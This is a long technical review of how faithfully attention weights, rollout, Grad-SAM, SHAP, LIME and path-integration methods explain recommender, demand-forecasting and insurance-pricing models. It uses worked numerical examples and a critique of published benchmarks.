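Suppose a customer of an outdoor shop has bought a cookbook and a tent, and step 1 gives 1.39 for the cookbook and 0 for the tent. The exponentials are 4 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The shop scores a headlamp by comparing the output with the headlamp's vector. The score would be 0.1 if the cookbook had all the weight and 3.0 if the tent did. The actual score is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.68.

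| Purchase | Attention weight | Score at full weight | Part of the 0.68 | Score after deleting the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookbook | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 3.0 |
| Tent | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.1 |

The tent contributes 0.60 to the score with a quarter of the cookbook's weight, because an item's contribution depends on its value as well as its weight. Deleting the cookbook shifts all the weight to the tent and raises the score to 3.0. The cookbook's own contribution is positive, but it lowers the headlamp's score by taking weight away from the tent.

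Real transformers are harder to interpret than this. They usually stack several attention blocks, so from the second block onwards the network mixes representations that are already mixtures. Each block can also have several heads, each with its own set of weights. A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, so some information bypasses attention. The original transformer had six blocks with eight heads each, while sequential recommenders typically need only one or two of each.

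### Heat maps of purchases and words

Developers usually display attention weights as a heat map or a bar chart. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) gives the example of a network that classifies a film review as negative and puts a large weight on the word "waste". Highlighting that word makes it look like the reason for the classification. A recommender that processes customers' reviews can highlight words in the same way.

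In Baumhauer's example, SASRec recommended *Goldfinger* to a viewer based on 50 past films. A bar chart shows the attention scores for the ten most recent, including *Jaws*, *Rocky* and *E.T. the Extra-Terrestrial*. A streaming service could name the films with the highest scores in a "because you watched" message.

Another heat map, published by SASRec's developers, shows the average attention between films of four genres. Attention was mostly between films of the same genre, although the model had no information about genres. Baumhauer tried to reproduce this with 10,000 pairs of random sequences, each of 200 films, and got a map with stripes instead of blocks. Its colours covered weights from about 0.0046 to 0.0054. Equal weights for 200 films would be 0.005 each, so the strong contrast on the map represented differences of at most about 8 per cent from an equal weight. Baumhauer counts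 the genre pattern in favour of attention as an explanation. A pattern that people recognise is evidence of plausibility, but it doesn't show whether those small differences affected any recommendation.

### The debate of 2019

Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both claims on networks that classified texts, answered questions or compared sentences. Most used a bidirectional LSTM, which processes a text in both directions before the attention step, so each word's representation already contains information about the words around it.

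They first compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings based on gradients and on deleting one word at a time. Across datasets and classes, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with the gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 with single deletions. When a simpler network processed each word separately before the attention step, the τ with the gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

They then changed only the attention weights of trained networks. In the film review, they moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Shuffling that review's weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. This can happen when the representations all carry much the same information. If the cookbook and the tent would each give the headlamp a score of 0.7 at full weight, the score is 0.7 whatever the weights are. A heat map that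 highlights either purchase is then misleading.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the attention weights of chosen words or sentences to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the network's decision about a text's topic or a review's rating changed. Without rescaling, the later steps would have received inputs unlike those in training, where the weights always added up to 1.

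Removing the sentence with the most attention usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in one type of network, neither removal changed the decision for 84 to 90 per cent of texts. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items in order of attention until the decision changed, and compared this with other orders. One of these ranked items by the gradient with respect to each attention weight. This gradient is 0.1 for the cookbook and 3.0 for the tent. In all 16 networks that mixed in context before the attention step, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In networks without this mixing, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

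Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the low correlations but objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the altered weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have several explanations, so finding a second one does not refute the first.

They proposed four tests of their own:

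- **Equal weights.** They forced a network to give every word the same weight. On two news datasets its accuracy barely changed, so attention was unnecessary there and could not explain much. On a task of identifying diabetes from hospital records, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell from 0.78 to 0.71.
- **Repeated training.** They trained eight networks from different random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. It was stable for sentences from film reviews but not for patients without diabetes, for whom very different altered weights are therefore less surprising.
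- **A simpler network.** They fed the weights to a new network that processes each word on its own. On the diabetes task, its F1 score was 0.40 with equal weights, 0.70 with weights it learned itself and 0.75 with the LSTM's weights.
- **A trained adversary.** They trained whole networks to imitate the original's predictions while using weights as different as possible. This worked on all four datasets they tried. On one set of film reviews, predictions differed by only 0.014 on average, although the weights were far apart.

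The simpler network performed poorly when guided by the adversary's weights on three of the four datasets, with an F1 score of 0.50 on diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about which words matter. However, like ROAR, the test trains a new network instead of testing the original one.

The adversary is also weaker evidence against attention than it first appears, because it is a different network. Two networks can reach the same outputs by different steps, so each map may correctly describe its own network. Changing the weights inside one trained network is a more relevant test. If the prediction stays the same, the network would have reached it without giving "waste" a large weight, and it is wrong to read the heat map as showing that this weight was the reason. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves concluded that their results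 should make anyone looking for the one faithful explanation in the weights cautious.

### Whether an input helps or hurts

Attention weights are never negative, so a large weight can mark an input that counts against the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. They removed the input with the largest explanation weight, positive or negative, and checked whether the network's confidence moved in the direction the weight implied. They tested nine explanation methods on nine datasets of texts and images, and averaged the results over three ways of removing an input.

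The most attended input turned out to lower the network's confidence in 28 to 40 per cent of cases on three of the datasets. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient reduced the error rate to between 2 and 6 per cent:

| Explanation | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
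| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

In the headlamp example, the weights rank the cookbook first, which is an error under the test because deleting the cookbook raises the score. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the cookbook and 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.60 for the tent. The tent now ranks first, and deleting it lowers the score. But the cookbook's product is still positive, which is wrong because deleting the cookbook raises the score. The test misses this error because it checks only the top input. The product also treats each weight as if it could change independently, but a larger weight for the cookbook means a smaller one for the tent.

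Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and two other common measures gave similar scores to explanations with the right and the wrong sign. Liu and colleagues suggest that these measures can hide an error in the first input because they cover many inputs at once. The first input matters most for a recommender that shows only one reason. The *Goldfinger* chart contains such an error. *E.T.* has a large attention score, but its negative Shapley value means it made the recommendation less likely, so the explanation "Because you watched *E.T.*" would reverse its actual effect.

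Recent studies of language models also give reason for caution about attention weights. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares cases in which a model obeyed an instruction not to use a particular word with cases in which it failed. In the hardest cases, the forbidden word received an average attention weight of 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way, so the weights did not distinguish success from failure. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recommends using attention maps to form hypotheses, then testing them by ablation (disabling parts of the network). Some developers still defend attention as a partial explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case, and supports its attention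 scores by removing the sentences that received the most attention and checking how the predictions change.

### Tracing attention through the layers

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, addresses the problem of mixtures. It follows the weights back from the last block to the original items. For a network with b blocks, it multiplies one matrix for each block:

rollout = (½A_b + ½I) × … × (½A₁ + ½I)

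Each A holds one block's attention weights, averaged over the block's heads. The identity matrix I represents the skip connection, which carries each position's representation forward unchanged. The last row of the result contains one number for each item in the history.

Suppose SASRec has two blocks and a customer has bought a tent and then a stove. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the tent's position attends only to itself. In the first block, the stove's position puts 0.6 of its weight on the tent and 0.4 on itself. In the second block, it puts 0.2 on the tent's position and 0.8 on its own. Based on the last block alone, the tent's share is 0.2. But the stove's position already contains part of the tent after the first block, so tracing the weights through both blocks gives the tent a share of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. Including the skip connections reduces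 this to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, which is the rollout score.

Rollout assumes that attention and the skip connection contribute equally, but a trained network may rely much more on one than the other. Rollout also uses only the attention weights, so it cannot detect when a purchase with a small weight supplies most of the score, and it cannot assign negative values to purchases that count against the recommendation.

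Grad-SAM (gradient self-attention maps) multiplies a transformer's attention weights by their gradients, as Liu and colleagues did. It first sets negative gradients to zero, so that it highlights only the connections that raise the score, and then averages the products over heads and blocks. Other methods combine gradients with rollout. Baumhauer tried one on recommenders but dropped it because early results were not promising.

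### Two defences from recommender research

Matamoros Aragon, Zoppis and Manzoni (2023), in *When Attention Turn To Be Explanation*, trained a recommender whose attention weights were meant to match its recommendations. Training penalised both inaccurate rating predictions and attention weights that differed from the user's actual ratings. The system's explanation for a recommendation was that a similar user had rated the item highly. The predicted scores changed when the researchers shuffled the weights, so they concluded that attention can explain recommendations.

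Their evidence is a set of charts for 20 users and 250 films, with no measure of effect size. The weights resemble the ratings because training rewarded that resemblance. Shuffling is also a weak test of whether the largest weight marks the most important item. Swapping the weights of the cookbook and the tent changes the headlamp's score from 0.68 to 2.42, yet the original weights rank the wrong purchase first.

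Baumhauer's study is larger, with two recommenders and four datasets of film ratings, video games and beauty products. It compares attention with the size of the gradient for each past item, and with Shapley values whose signs Baumhauer removed because attention has none. For SASRec with three blocks, the average rank correlations were:

| Dataset | Last block's weights and gradients | Rollout and gradients | Rollout and Shapley values |
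|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Steam games | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Amazon beauty products | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Amazon video games | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.13 |

On every dataset, the first block's weights agreed with the gradients better than the last block's did. This fits the 2019 findings, because in the first block each representation still belongs to a single item. Rollout agreed even better, and in one-block models its correlation with the gradients was at least 0.96. Baumhauer concludes that rollout is a promising basis for explaining sequential recommenders, although the raw weights may not be.

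### Agreement with gradients

A high correlation with gradients shows that attention is faithful only if the gradient ranking is faithful and could have differed from the attention ranking. Both conditions are doubtful here. In a network consisting of a single attention layer, a small change in an item's vector passes through the same value matrix as every other item's and is then multiplied by the item's attention weight. If the weights stay fixed, the size of each item's gradient is therefore its weight times a constant shared by all items. The cookbook's weight and gradient are both four times the tent's, so the two rankings agree and both miss the tent's larger contribution.

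Baumhauer acknowledges that some correlation is unsurprising, because a larger weight makes the model more sensitive to an item, but adds that high agreement is not mathematically guaranteed, since it dropped to 0.71 on two datasets. That argument is fair for deep networks, but the near-perfect agreement in one-block models is probably largely due to the weight's direct effect on sensitivity. The much lower correlations with Shapley values, which depend on how the score changes when items are absent, support this explanation.

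Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, object to using agreement between methods as a test. They compared rollout with five attribution methods on DistilBERT, a small language model, and found average τ values of only 0.05 to 0.27. But the established methods hardly agreed with one another. On one dataset, LIME and a gradient-based method called DeepLIFT had a τ of 0.003. Agreement was clearly higher, at 0.39 to 0.55, only for pairs in which one method is built on the other, such as integrated gradients and GradientSHAP. Agreement may therefore depend more on how the two methods work than on the model. By the same argument, the low correlations that Jain and Wallace reported are weak evidence against attention.

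Neely and colleagues suggest asking people whether explanations match their intuition for a particular use. That would measure plausibility, so it cannot replace a test of faithfulness.

Baumhauer's deletion test is better evidence than the correlations because it depends on the recommender's behaviour. It removes past items in the order each method gives and measures how much the predicted probabilities change across the whole catalogue. For two-block models, attention, rollout and gradients did about equally well, and all of them beat a random order. Shapley values did worse than attention for SASRec and very slightly better for BERT4Rec. Their poor result for SASRec may be partly due to sampling, since Baumhauer estimated them from 1,024 random subsets of histories with up to 50 items. They also explain the score of only one recommended item, while the test measures changes across the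 whole catalogue.

The test counts a change in either direction, so it supports using attention to find influential items but not to find reasons in favour of a recommendation. Baumhauer suggests deleting each past item in turn and keeping only the highly attended items whose removal lowers the recommended item's score. This takes one run per item. The deletions then provide the evidence, and attention only narrows down the candidates.

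### Attention in demand forecasts

A forecasting model can apply attention to past dates as SASRec applies it to past purchases. Lim and colleagues introduced the Temporal Fusion Transformer in 2019, tested it on retail sales among other data, and presented its attention weights as the importance of each earlier time step. Its heads all share the same values, so averaging their weights makes sense. This removes one source of confusion, but two dates can still have very different values, like the cookbook and the tent. In the insurance model LocalGLMnet, "attention" instead means coefficients that multiply the input features directly.

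Weights over dates also do not show how demand responds to price. Suppose two networks forecast a hotel's bookings for a Saturday in May, and both put most of their weight on the same Saturday last year. One predicts 40 bookings at €100 and 28 at €120, and the other predicts 40 and 39. With a cost of €30 per occupied room, the price rule sets a price of €100 for the first forecast and €120 for the second. The two heat maps can be identical, because the proposed price may enter the network after the attention step.

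Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, Liu and colleagues, and Baumhauer ran their experiments on texts, images and item histories, so their error rates may not hold for sales records. To test a forecasting model directly, an auditor could take a date with a high attention weight, replace its records with those of a typical date, and rerun the forecast at each price the hotel is considering.

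## Head-to-head tests on recommender models

Researchers who introduce an explanation method usually compare it with a few similar methods, which is little help to a shop choosing between LIME, Shapley values and attention weights. Three studies from 2026 compare a wider range of methods on recommenders. A team at the US bank Capital One compared ten methods, the team that developed SPINRec compared it with nine others, and a third team re-implemented and tested eleven.

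### Explaining one network and probing another

The Capital One researchers, Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution*, studied networks that process a person's history in order. They wanted to avoid both off-distribution inputs and the repeated retraining that ROAR requires, so they trained two networks with the same architecture. The first learns from complete histories, and the explanation methods explain its outputs. The second, called the probe, learns from histories in which zeros replace each interaction with a probability of 5 per cent. The probe is used to gaps, so the researchers run the deletion test on it:

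1. They use an explanation method to score every interaction in a history for the first network.
2. They sort the interactions by score and divide them into 20 groups. A history of 100 videos gives groups of five.
3. They mask one group at a time, run the probe, and average its predicted probability over all test histories.
4. They calculate the correlation between the groups' average scores and these probabilities.

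If the explanations are faithful, masking the highest-scored group of interactions lowers the probability most, so −1 is the best result. Random scores should give about 0. A positive result means the probability falls least when the highest-scored group is masked.

The KuaiRand dataset records how people use a short-video service. The networks predict whether a user will watch the latest video for at least 18 seconds, based on the user's last 100 or 1,000 interactions. Pandey and colleagues used only 100 users to limit computation. On MovieLens, the networks predict the next film from the last 200. The convolutional network in the table combines neighbouring interactions with small filters, and the other three are transformers.

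| Network | Method | KuaiRand, length 100 | KuaiRand, length 1,000 | MovieLens, length 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Integrated gradients | −0.97 | −0.91 | −0.95 |
| Convolutional | GradientSHAP | −0.99 | −0.94 | −0.79 |
| Convolutional | DeepLIFT | −0.98 | −0.93 | −0.80 |
| Convolutional | KernelSHAP | −0.98 | −0.82 | −0.87 |
| Convolutional | LIME | −0.58 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| Convolutional | Grad-CAM | +0.07 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
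| Plain Transformer | Attention | +0.93 | +0.18 | −0.95 |
| Plain Transformer | Grad-SAM | −0.83 | −0.31 | −0.99 |
| SASRec | Attention | +0.38 | +0.14 | −0.03 |
| SASRec | Grad-SAM | −0.95 | −0.98 | −0.90 |
| BERT4Rec | Attention | −0.75 | −0.53 | −0.94 |
| BERT4Rec | Grad-SAM | −0.88 | −0.92 | −0.96 |
| None | Random scores | −0.07 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

DeepLIFT-SHAP, a variant that averages over several baselines, scored exactly the same as DeepLIFT, probably because all its baselines were close to zero. The tenth method, TimeSliver, is a network that calculates its own explanations. It scored −0.96, −0.89 and −0.84, but Pandey was also the first author of the paper that introduced it.

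The clearest result is the difference between attention and Grad-SAM, which weights attention by its gradients. On short KuaiRand histories, attention in the plain Transformer scored +0.93, close to the worst possible result, while Grad-SAM scored −0.83. Pandey and colleagues applied both methods to the same network and tested them with the same probe, so the difference comes from the explanations. They computed the attention scores by tracing the weights back through all layers, as rollout does, rather than using only the last layer's weights.

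LIME did badly on KuaiRand but beat KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP on MovieLens. Its surrogate has one coefficient for each interaction, and it usually takes well over 1,000 sampled histories to fit 1,000 coefficients reliably. The paper does not report the number of samples, so LIME's −0.22 may be partly due to using too few.

### Grad-SAM on long histories

For the plain Transformer, Pandey and colleagues also measured Grad-SAM at seven history lengths on KuaiRand:

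| Length | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 500 | 750 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-SAM's score | −0.75 | −0.83 | −0.81 | −0.95 | −0.37 | −0.67 | −0.31 |

The proposed explanation for the loss of faithfulness is that softmax makes attention weights more alike as a history gets longer, so the interactions that matter are harder to pick out. This cannot be the whole explanation, because SASRec and BERT4Rec also use softmax, and Grad-SAM scored −0.98 and −0.92 on them at length 1,000. The loss of faithfulness is therefore a finding about one network, and the decline is uneven even in that network.

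The comparison with SASRec and BERT4Rec depends on inconsistently reported results. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers trained these two recommenders only on MovieLens. Yet the paper reports their explanation scores, parameter counts and prediction accuracy on KuaiRand, and leaves their KuaiRand cells blank only in a table on popularity bias. The appendix sentence may be out of date, but until the researchers clarify it, the MovieLens figures for these two recommenders are safer to use.

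### Weaknesses of the two-network test

Like ROAR, the benchmark tests a different model from the one the methods explain. If customers nearly always buy a tent and a stove together, the explained network might rely on the tent and the probe on the stove. An explanation that correctly identifies the tent would then score poorly.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) show in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* that this can happen without a deliberate design change. They trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in random factors such as the starting parameters. According to attribution methods, networks with similar accuracy could make the same prediction from different features. They used tabular and image data, so the size of the problem for recommenders is unknown.

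In an earlier method, *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) keep the probe closer to the original model by training that model a little further on randomly masked inputs. They also checked their measure by adding increasing amounts of noise to a good explanation method, so they knew in advance how the resulting versions should rank. Pandey and colleagues' only comparable check is that random scores get a result near 0. This shows that their measure does not reward noise, but not that it ranks reasonable methods correctly.

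Averaging over test histories can also hide wrong explanations. Suppose a recommender gives a headlamp a probability of 0.60 for each of 100 customers, and an explanation method divides the items in each history into three groups with average scores of 3, 2 and 1. For 70 customers, masking the groups lowers the probability by 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, respectively. For the other 30, the explanation is backwards, and the drops are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The average probabilities after masking are 0.576, 0.580 and 0.584. Their correlation with the scores is −1, a perfect result, even though 30 of the 100 explanations rank the groups in the wrong order.

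A single group can also dominate the correlation. On MovieLens, integrated gradients gave by far the highest scores to the most recent films. If a network relies mostly on those films, any method that puts them in the top group will score close to −1, even if it orders the other 190 at random. On KuaiRand, importance was spread evenly over the history, so a method had to get more of the order right to score well. This difference might explain why LIME did so much better on MovieLens.

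The benchmark also discards the signs of the attribution scores. Each interaction enters the network as a list of numbers, and the attribution methods score each number. Pandey and colleagues combine an interaction's scores by taking their Euclidean length, which is never negative. For example, if an interaction has two numbers with scores of 3 and −4, the scores sum to −1, which means the interaction slightly lowers the output, but their Euclidean length is 5. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether integrated gradients or SHAP correctly separates reasons for a recommendation from reasons against it.

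The tests applied LIME and the SHAP methods only to the convolutional network, and attention and Grad-SAM only to transformers. KernelSHAP's −0.98 and attention's +0.93 therefore come from different networks as well as different methods. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that accurate models of different types can have different attributions even when they classify a person identically, so the network could have a large effect. The table supports comparisons between methods on the same network, but it cannot show that SHAP would beat Grad-SAM on SASRec.

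### Attention in SASRec

Attention scored −0.03 for SASRec on MovieLens when Pandey and colleagues looked for a fall in one item's probability. Baumhauer counted changes in either direction across the whole catalogue, and found that deleting films in order of attention rollout changed SASRec's predictions about as much as deleting them in order of gradients. The two tests measure different things, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

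SASRec's skip connections may also contribute to attention's low score. Kozaki, Sakurai and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Dominance as a Structural Account of Last-Item Reliance*, shuffled the films in each MovieLens history. Accuracy fell moderately when the last film stayed in place, and much more when they shuffled that film too. They traced this reliance on the last film to the skip connection, which bypasses attention. Attention weights usually change gradually from one position to the next, so they don't show the sharp difference between the last film and the one before it. Kozaki and colleagues did not test whether this accounts for attention's low score.

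### SPINRec and its margins

SPINRec adapts integrated gradients, also called path integration, to unordered purchase histories. Like GradientSHAP, it follows a straight line from a baseline to the input and averages the gradients along the way. An item's attribution is its average gradient times the difference between its value in the customer's history and its value in the baseline.

The usual baseline is an empty history. An item the customer has never bought is 0 in both the baseline and the customer's history, so its attribution is always 0. Barkan and colleagues use other customers' histories as baselines instead. Suppose a shop's model lowers the headlamp's score by 0.10 for anyone who owns a lantern. For a customer without one, a baseline that includes a lantern gives the lantern an attribution of (0 − 1) × (−0.10) = +0.10. This correctly shows that the headlamp scores higher because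 the customer has no lantern. SPINRec generates explanations from several baselines and keeps the best-scoring one, but using more than about ten baselines brought little improvement.

The SPINRec paper tests its method on three recommenders. One uses matrix factorisation, and another is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses a customer's history into a few numbers and reconstructs scores from them. The third, neural collaborative filtering (NCF), combines matrix factorisation with a neural network. The datasets were MovieLens, Yahoo Music and Pinterest, although the paper itself contains no Pinterest results. The table shows how often a customer's top recommendation was still in the top five, averaged over the steps of a deletion test. Lower figures are better.

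| Recommender and dataset | SPINRec | Plain path integration | DeepSHAP | LXR | LIME-RS | SHAP4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, MovieLens | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| VAE, MovieLens | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| NCF, MovieLens | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Matrix factorisation, Yahoo | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
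| VAE, Yahoo | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| NCF, Yahoo | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

SPINRec beats LIME-RS by 0.05 to 0.31 and SHAP4Rec by 0.28 to 0.41. But plain path integration from an empty history trails SPINRec by at most 0.05, so most of the improvement does not depend on the new baselines.

DeepSHAP and SHAP4Rec both estimate Shapley values, but their scores differ widely. DeepSHAP passes contributions back through the network, while SHAP4Rec uses a coarse approximation with ten clusters. SHAP4Rec's poor scores are therefore evidence against that approximation rather than against Shapley values in general. The version of LIME-RS tested here varies the customer's history, whereas the original mainly varied the film, so the table does not show how good LIME-RS's genre explanations are.

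All six developers of SPINRec also worked on the refined metrics of Baklanov and colleagues, and three of them worked on the 2024 metrics used in the table. This overlap is not a fault in itself, and their own earlier method, LXR, did worse than SPINRec. But SPINRec uses a metric of the same kind to pick the best of several candidate explanations, so the comparison with plain path integration does not separate the effect of this selection from the effect of realistic baselines. The metrics also delete only items that the customer has, so they do not test SPINRec's claim about the missing lantern.

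A short explanation often does not account for the recommendation, even with the best method. For matrix factorisation on MovieLens, deleting the four films that SPINRec ranked as most important to the recommendation left it in the top five for 91 per cent of users, compared with 95 per cent for LIME-RS and 99 per cent for SHAP4Rec. For NCF, the figures were 64 per cent for SPINRec, 82 per cent for LIME-RS and 93 per cent for SHAP4Rec.

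### Eleven methods under one protocol

Nguyen and colleagues ran the same tests on eleven counterfactual explanation methods, none of which they had developed, using six recommenders and three datasets. Some methods score every item in a user's history, and others return a set of interactions whose removal should change the recommendation. The researchers retuned every method for these tests using some of the metrics they then reported, so the scores are somewhat optimistic, but all the methods had the same advantage.

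LXR kept its published lead for matrix factorisation. The table gives the same kind of deletion score as SPINRec's, but for the top three. Lower is again better. ACCENT estimates how the recommender would have changed if an interaction had been missing from its training data.

| Dataset | LXR | LIME-RS | SHAP | ACCENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Fashion | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| MovieLens | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
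| Yahoo | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The Amazon results provide little evidence about faithfulness because customers there average only 5.5 purchases, so almost any deletion changes the recommendations. LIME-RS scored 0.147 when deletion started with the purchases it ranked most important and 0.150 when deletion started with the least important, so its ranking was hardly better than the reverse. On MovieLens, the two scores were 0.15 and 0.60. LIME-RS was the best of the four methods there at identifying films that don't matter. LXR was the worst at this but the best at identifying films that do.

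LXR did not lead on every recommender. On DiffRec, which produces recommendations by gradually removing noise from a user's data, LIME-RS did much better than LXR. Nguyen and colleagues made this comparison only on the Amazon data.

On MovieLens, when each method had to select a set of films, deleting LXR's selection pushed the recommendation out of the top three 81 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for ACCENT. But LXR selected 11 films on average, while ACCENT selected one. LXR selects every item with a score above 0.5, however many there are.

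The trade-off is more extreme for recommenders that represent past interactions as a graph linking users and items. For one such recommender, LightGCN, a method called C2Explainer removed 98 per cent of the top three recommendations on MovieLens. But it changed about 222,000 connections in a dataset with 575,000, too many for any customer to understand as a reason. GREASE, which was designed for graph-based recommenders, succeeded 85 per cent of the time on Amazon but only 19 per cent on MovieLens and 27 per cent on Yahoo.

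### From one item to a list

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether each method could explain the whole top three or top five with one set of deletions that should remove all the recommended items. This is harder than removing one item. For matrix factorisation on MovieLens, LXR's deletion score rose from 0.13 for one item to 0.17 for the top three, LIME-RS's from 0.15 to 0.24, SHAP's from 0.18 to 0.27 and ACCENT's from 0.19 to 0.25. LXR and LIME-RS kept their places, while SHAP fell behind ACCENT.

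When LXR had to select one set of films to explain the whole top-three list, deleting that set removed 79 per cent of the top three on average, close to its success rate for single items. But it had to delete 16 films instead of 11, and almost five items instead of 2.5 on Yahoo. ACCENT and PRINCE, which searches for a minimal set of deletions, cannot produce a set for a whole list. CLEAR, a method for graphs, had the second-best success rate on Amazon for single items in the top three, but the worst for the list. It ran out of memory on the two larger datasets, so it is unclear whether the drop would also occur there.

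SHAP has the best score for Yahoo lists when the least important items go first, but this apparent change may be an error. The standard deviation printed beside that score is 0.32, which is typical of the single-item results, while the other methods' list results have standard deviations of about 0.18. The figure may be in the wrong column.

### Agreements and conflicts

Path integration has the best support across the studies. Pandey and colleagues found scores of −0.91 or better for integrated gradients in all three settings. The method also came close to SPINRec in Barkan and colleagues' tests, which used different recommenders and a different measure. Nguyen and colleagues did not test it.

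In all three studies, a form of LIME also beat a sampled form of SHAP on MovieLens. That order does not hold on every dataset, since KernelSHAP did far better than LIME on KuaiRand and SHAP did slightly better than LIME-RS on Amazon. Barkan and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both found that LXR beats LIME-RS for matrix factorisation on MovieLens and Yahoo, but by different margins. On MovieLens, LXR's score for the top five (lower is better) was 29 per cent lower than LIME-RS's in the first study and 8 per cent lower in the second.

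The scores are not comparable between studies. For matrix factorisation on MovieLens, LIME-RS scored 0.64 on the top-five deletion test in Barkan and colleagues' study and 0.17 in Nguyen and colleagues'. The difference may be partly because the first study explained only each user's top recommendation, while the second averaged over all five recommendations, and lower-ranked items are easier to displace. The two teams also trained their recommenders and tuned LIME-RS separately.

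Results for the DeepLIFT family conflict. On MovieLens, DeepSHAP beat LIME-RS on all three of Barkan and colleagues' recommenders. In the Capital One benchmark, however, DeepLIFT-SHAP, a similar method, did worse than LIME (−0.80 against −0.90, where more negative is better). The cause could be the convolutional network, the separate probe or the missing signs, but the published results do not show which.

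All three studies replace a deleted interaction with zeros, which could favour the same methods in each study and so explain some of their agreement. Plain path integration, for instance, also starts from zeros. When Picard and colleagues changed the replacement value in tests on images, the ranking of the methods changed.

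## Explaining the predictions behind insurance premiums and market prices

Unlike a recommender's score, which has no meaning outside the system, a pricing model's output is a prediction of a quantity such as claims, costs or sales, so its attributions can be in euros or dollars. Readers can easily mistake these amounts for how much the real cost would change if an input changed.

### From rating factors to dollar amounts

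Most insurers predict claims with a generalised linear model (GLM), which adds up weighted inputs and puts the total through a fixed function. In insurance, that function is usually the exponential:

prediction = exp(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ)

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so each input multiplies the prediction by its own factor, and a table of these factors is called a tariff. Suppose an insurer starts from 0.08 claims a year, with a factor of 1.5 for drivers under 25 and 0.9 for rural postcodes. The prediction for a young rural driver is 0.08 × 1.5 × 0.9 = 0.108 claims a year.

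US health insurers rely on these factors to justify their rates, as *Accurate and Interpretable Machine Learning for Transparent Pricing of Health Insurance Plans* (Kshirsagar, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) explains. In some markets they must file rates with state regulators every year, and their underwriters must be able to explain to a customer how they set a rate. The researchers, from the analytics company Lumiata, used the records of 14 million people to build a more complex model from boosted trees, which are many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. For 648 groups of employees, its average error in predicting monthly cost per member was 20 per cent lower than that of the insurer's own model. But it used about 4,000 inputs for each person and had no table of factors.

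Kshirsagar and colleagues used SHAP to explain a model's cost predictions. SHAP starts from the average cost and adds or subtracts an amount, in dollars per member per month, for each input, such as a diagnosis or a drug. An underwriter could show an employer the largest amounts as the reasons for a new rate. But it often took up to 500 inputs to account for 95 per cent of a group's predicted cost, so a list short enough to read may leave out much of the total.

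*Model Transparency and Interpretability* (Delcaillau, Ly and colleagues, 2022) surveys SHAP, LIME and similar tools for insurers, and uses a model of car-insurance claims to show how to adapt explanations to different audiences. A driver might learn, for example, that their age adds €40 to the expected cost of claims and their postcode adds €25. These amounts explain the prediction but not the premium, which also depends on the insurer's pricing rule.

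Kshirsagar and colleagues also suggest using SHAP values to adjust projected rates as well as to explain the model, although they did not test this. If the price of the diabetes drug glipizide were about to fall by 20 per cent, an insurer could multiply the SHAP values for glipizide costs by 0.80 and lower its projected rate. But a SHAP value can be entirely faithful to the model and still differ from the amount spent on the drug. Suppose a member's glipizide costs $10 a month and has a SHAP value of +$150, because people who take it have diabetes and tend to need other care. Multiplying the SHAP value by 0.80 lowers the predicted cost by $30 a month, while the insurer saves only $2.

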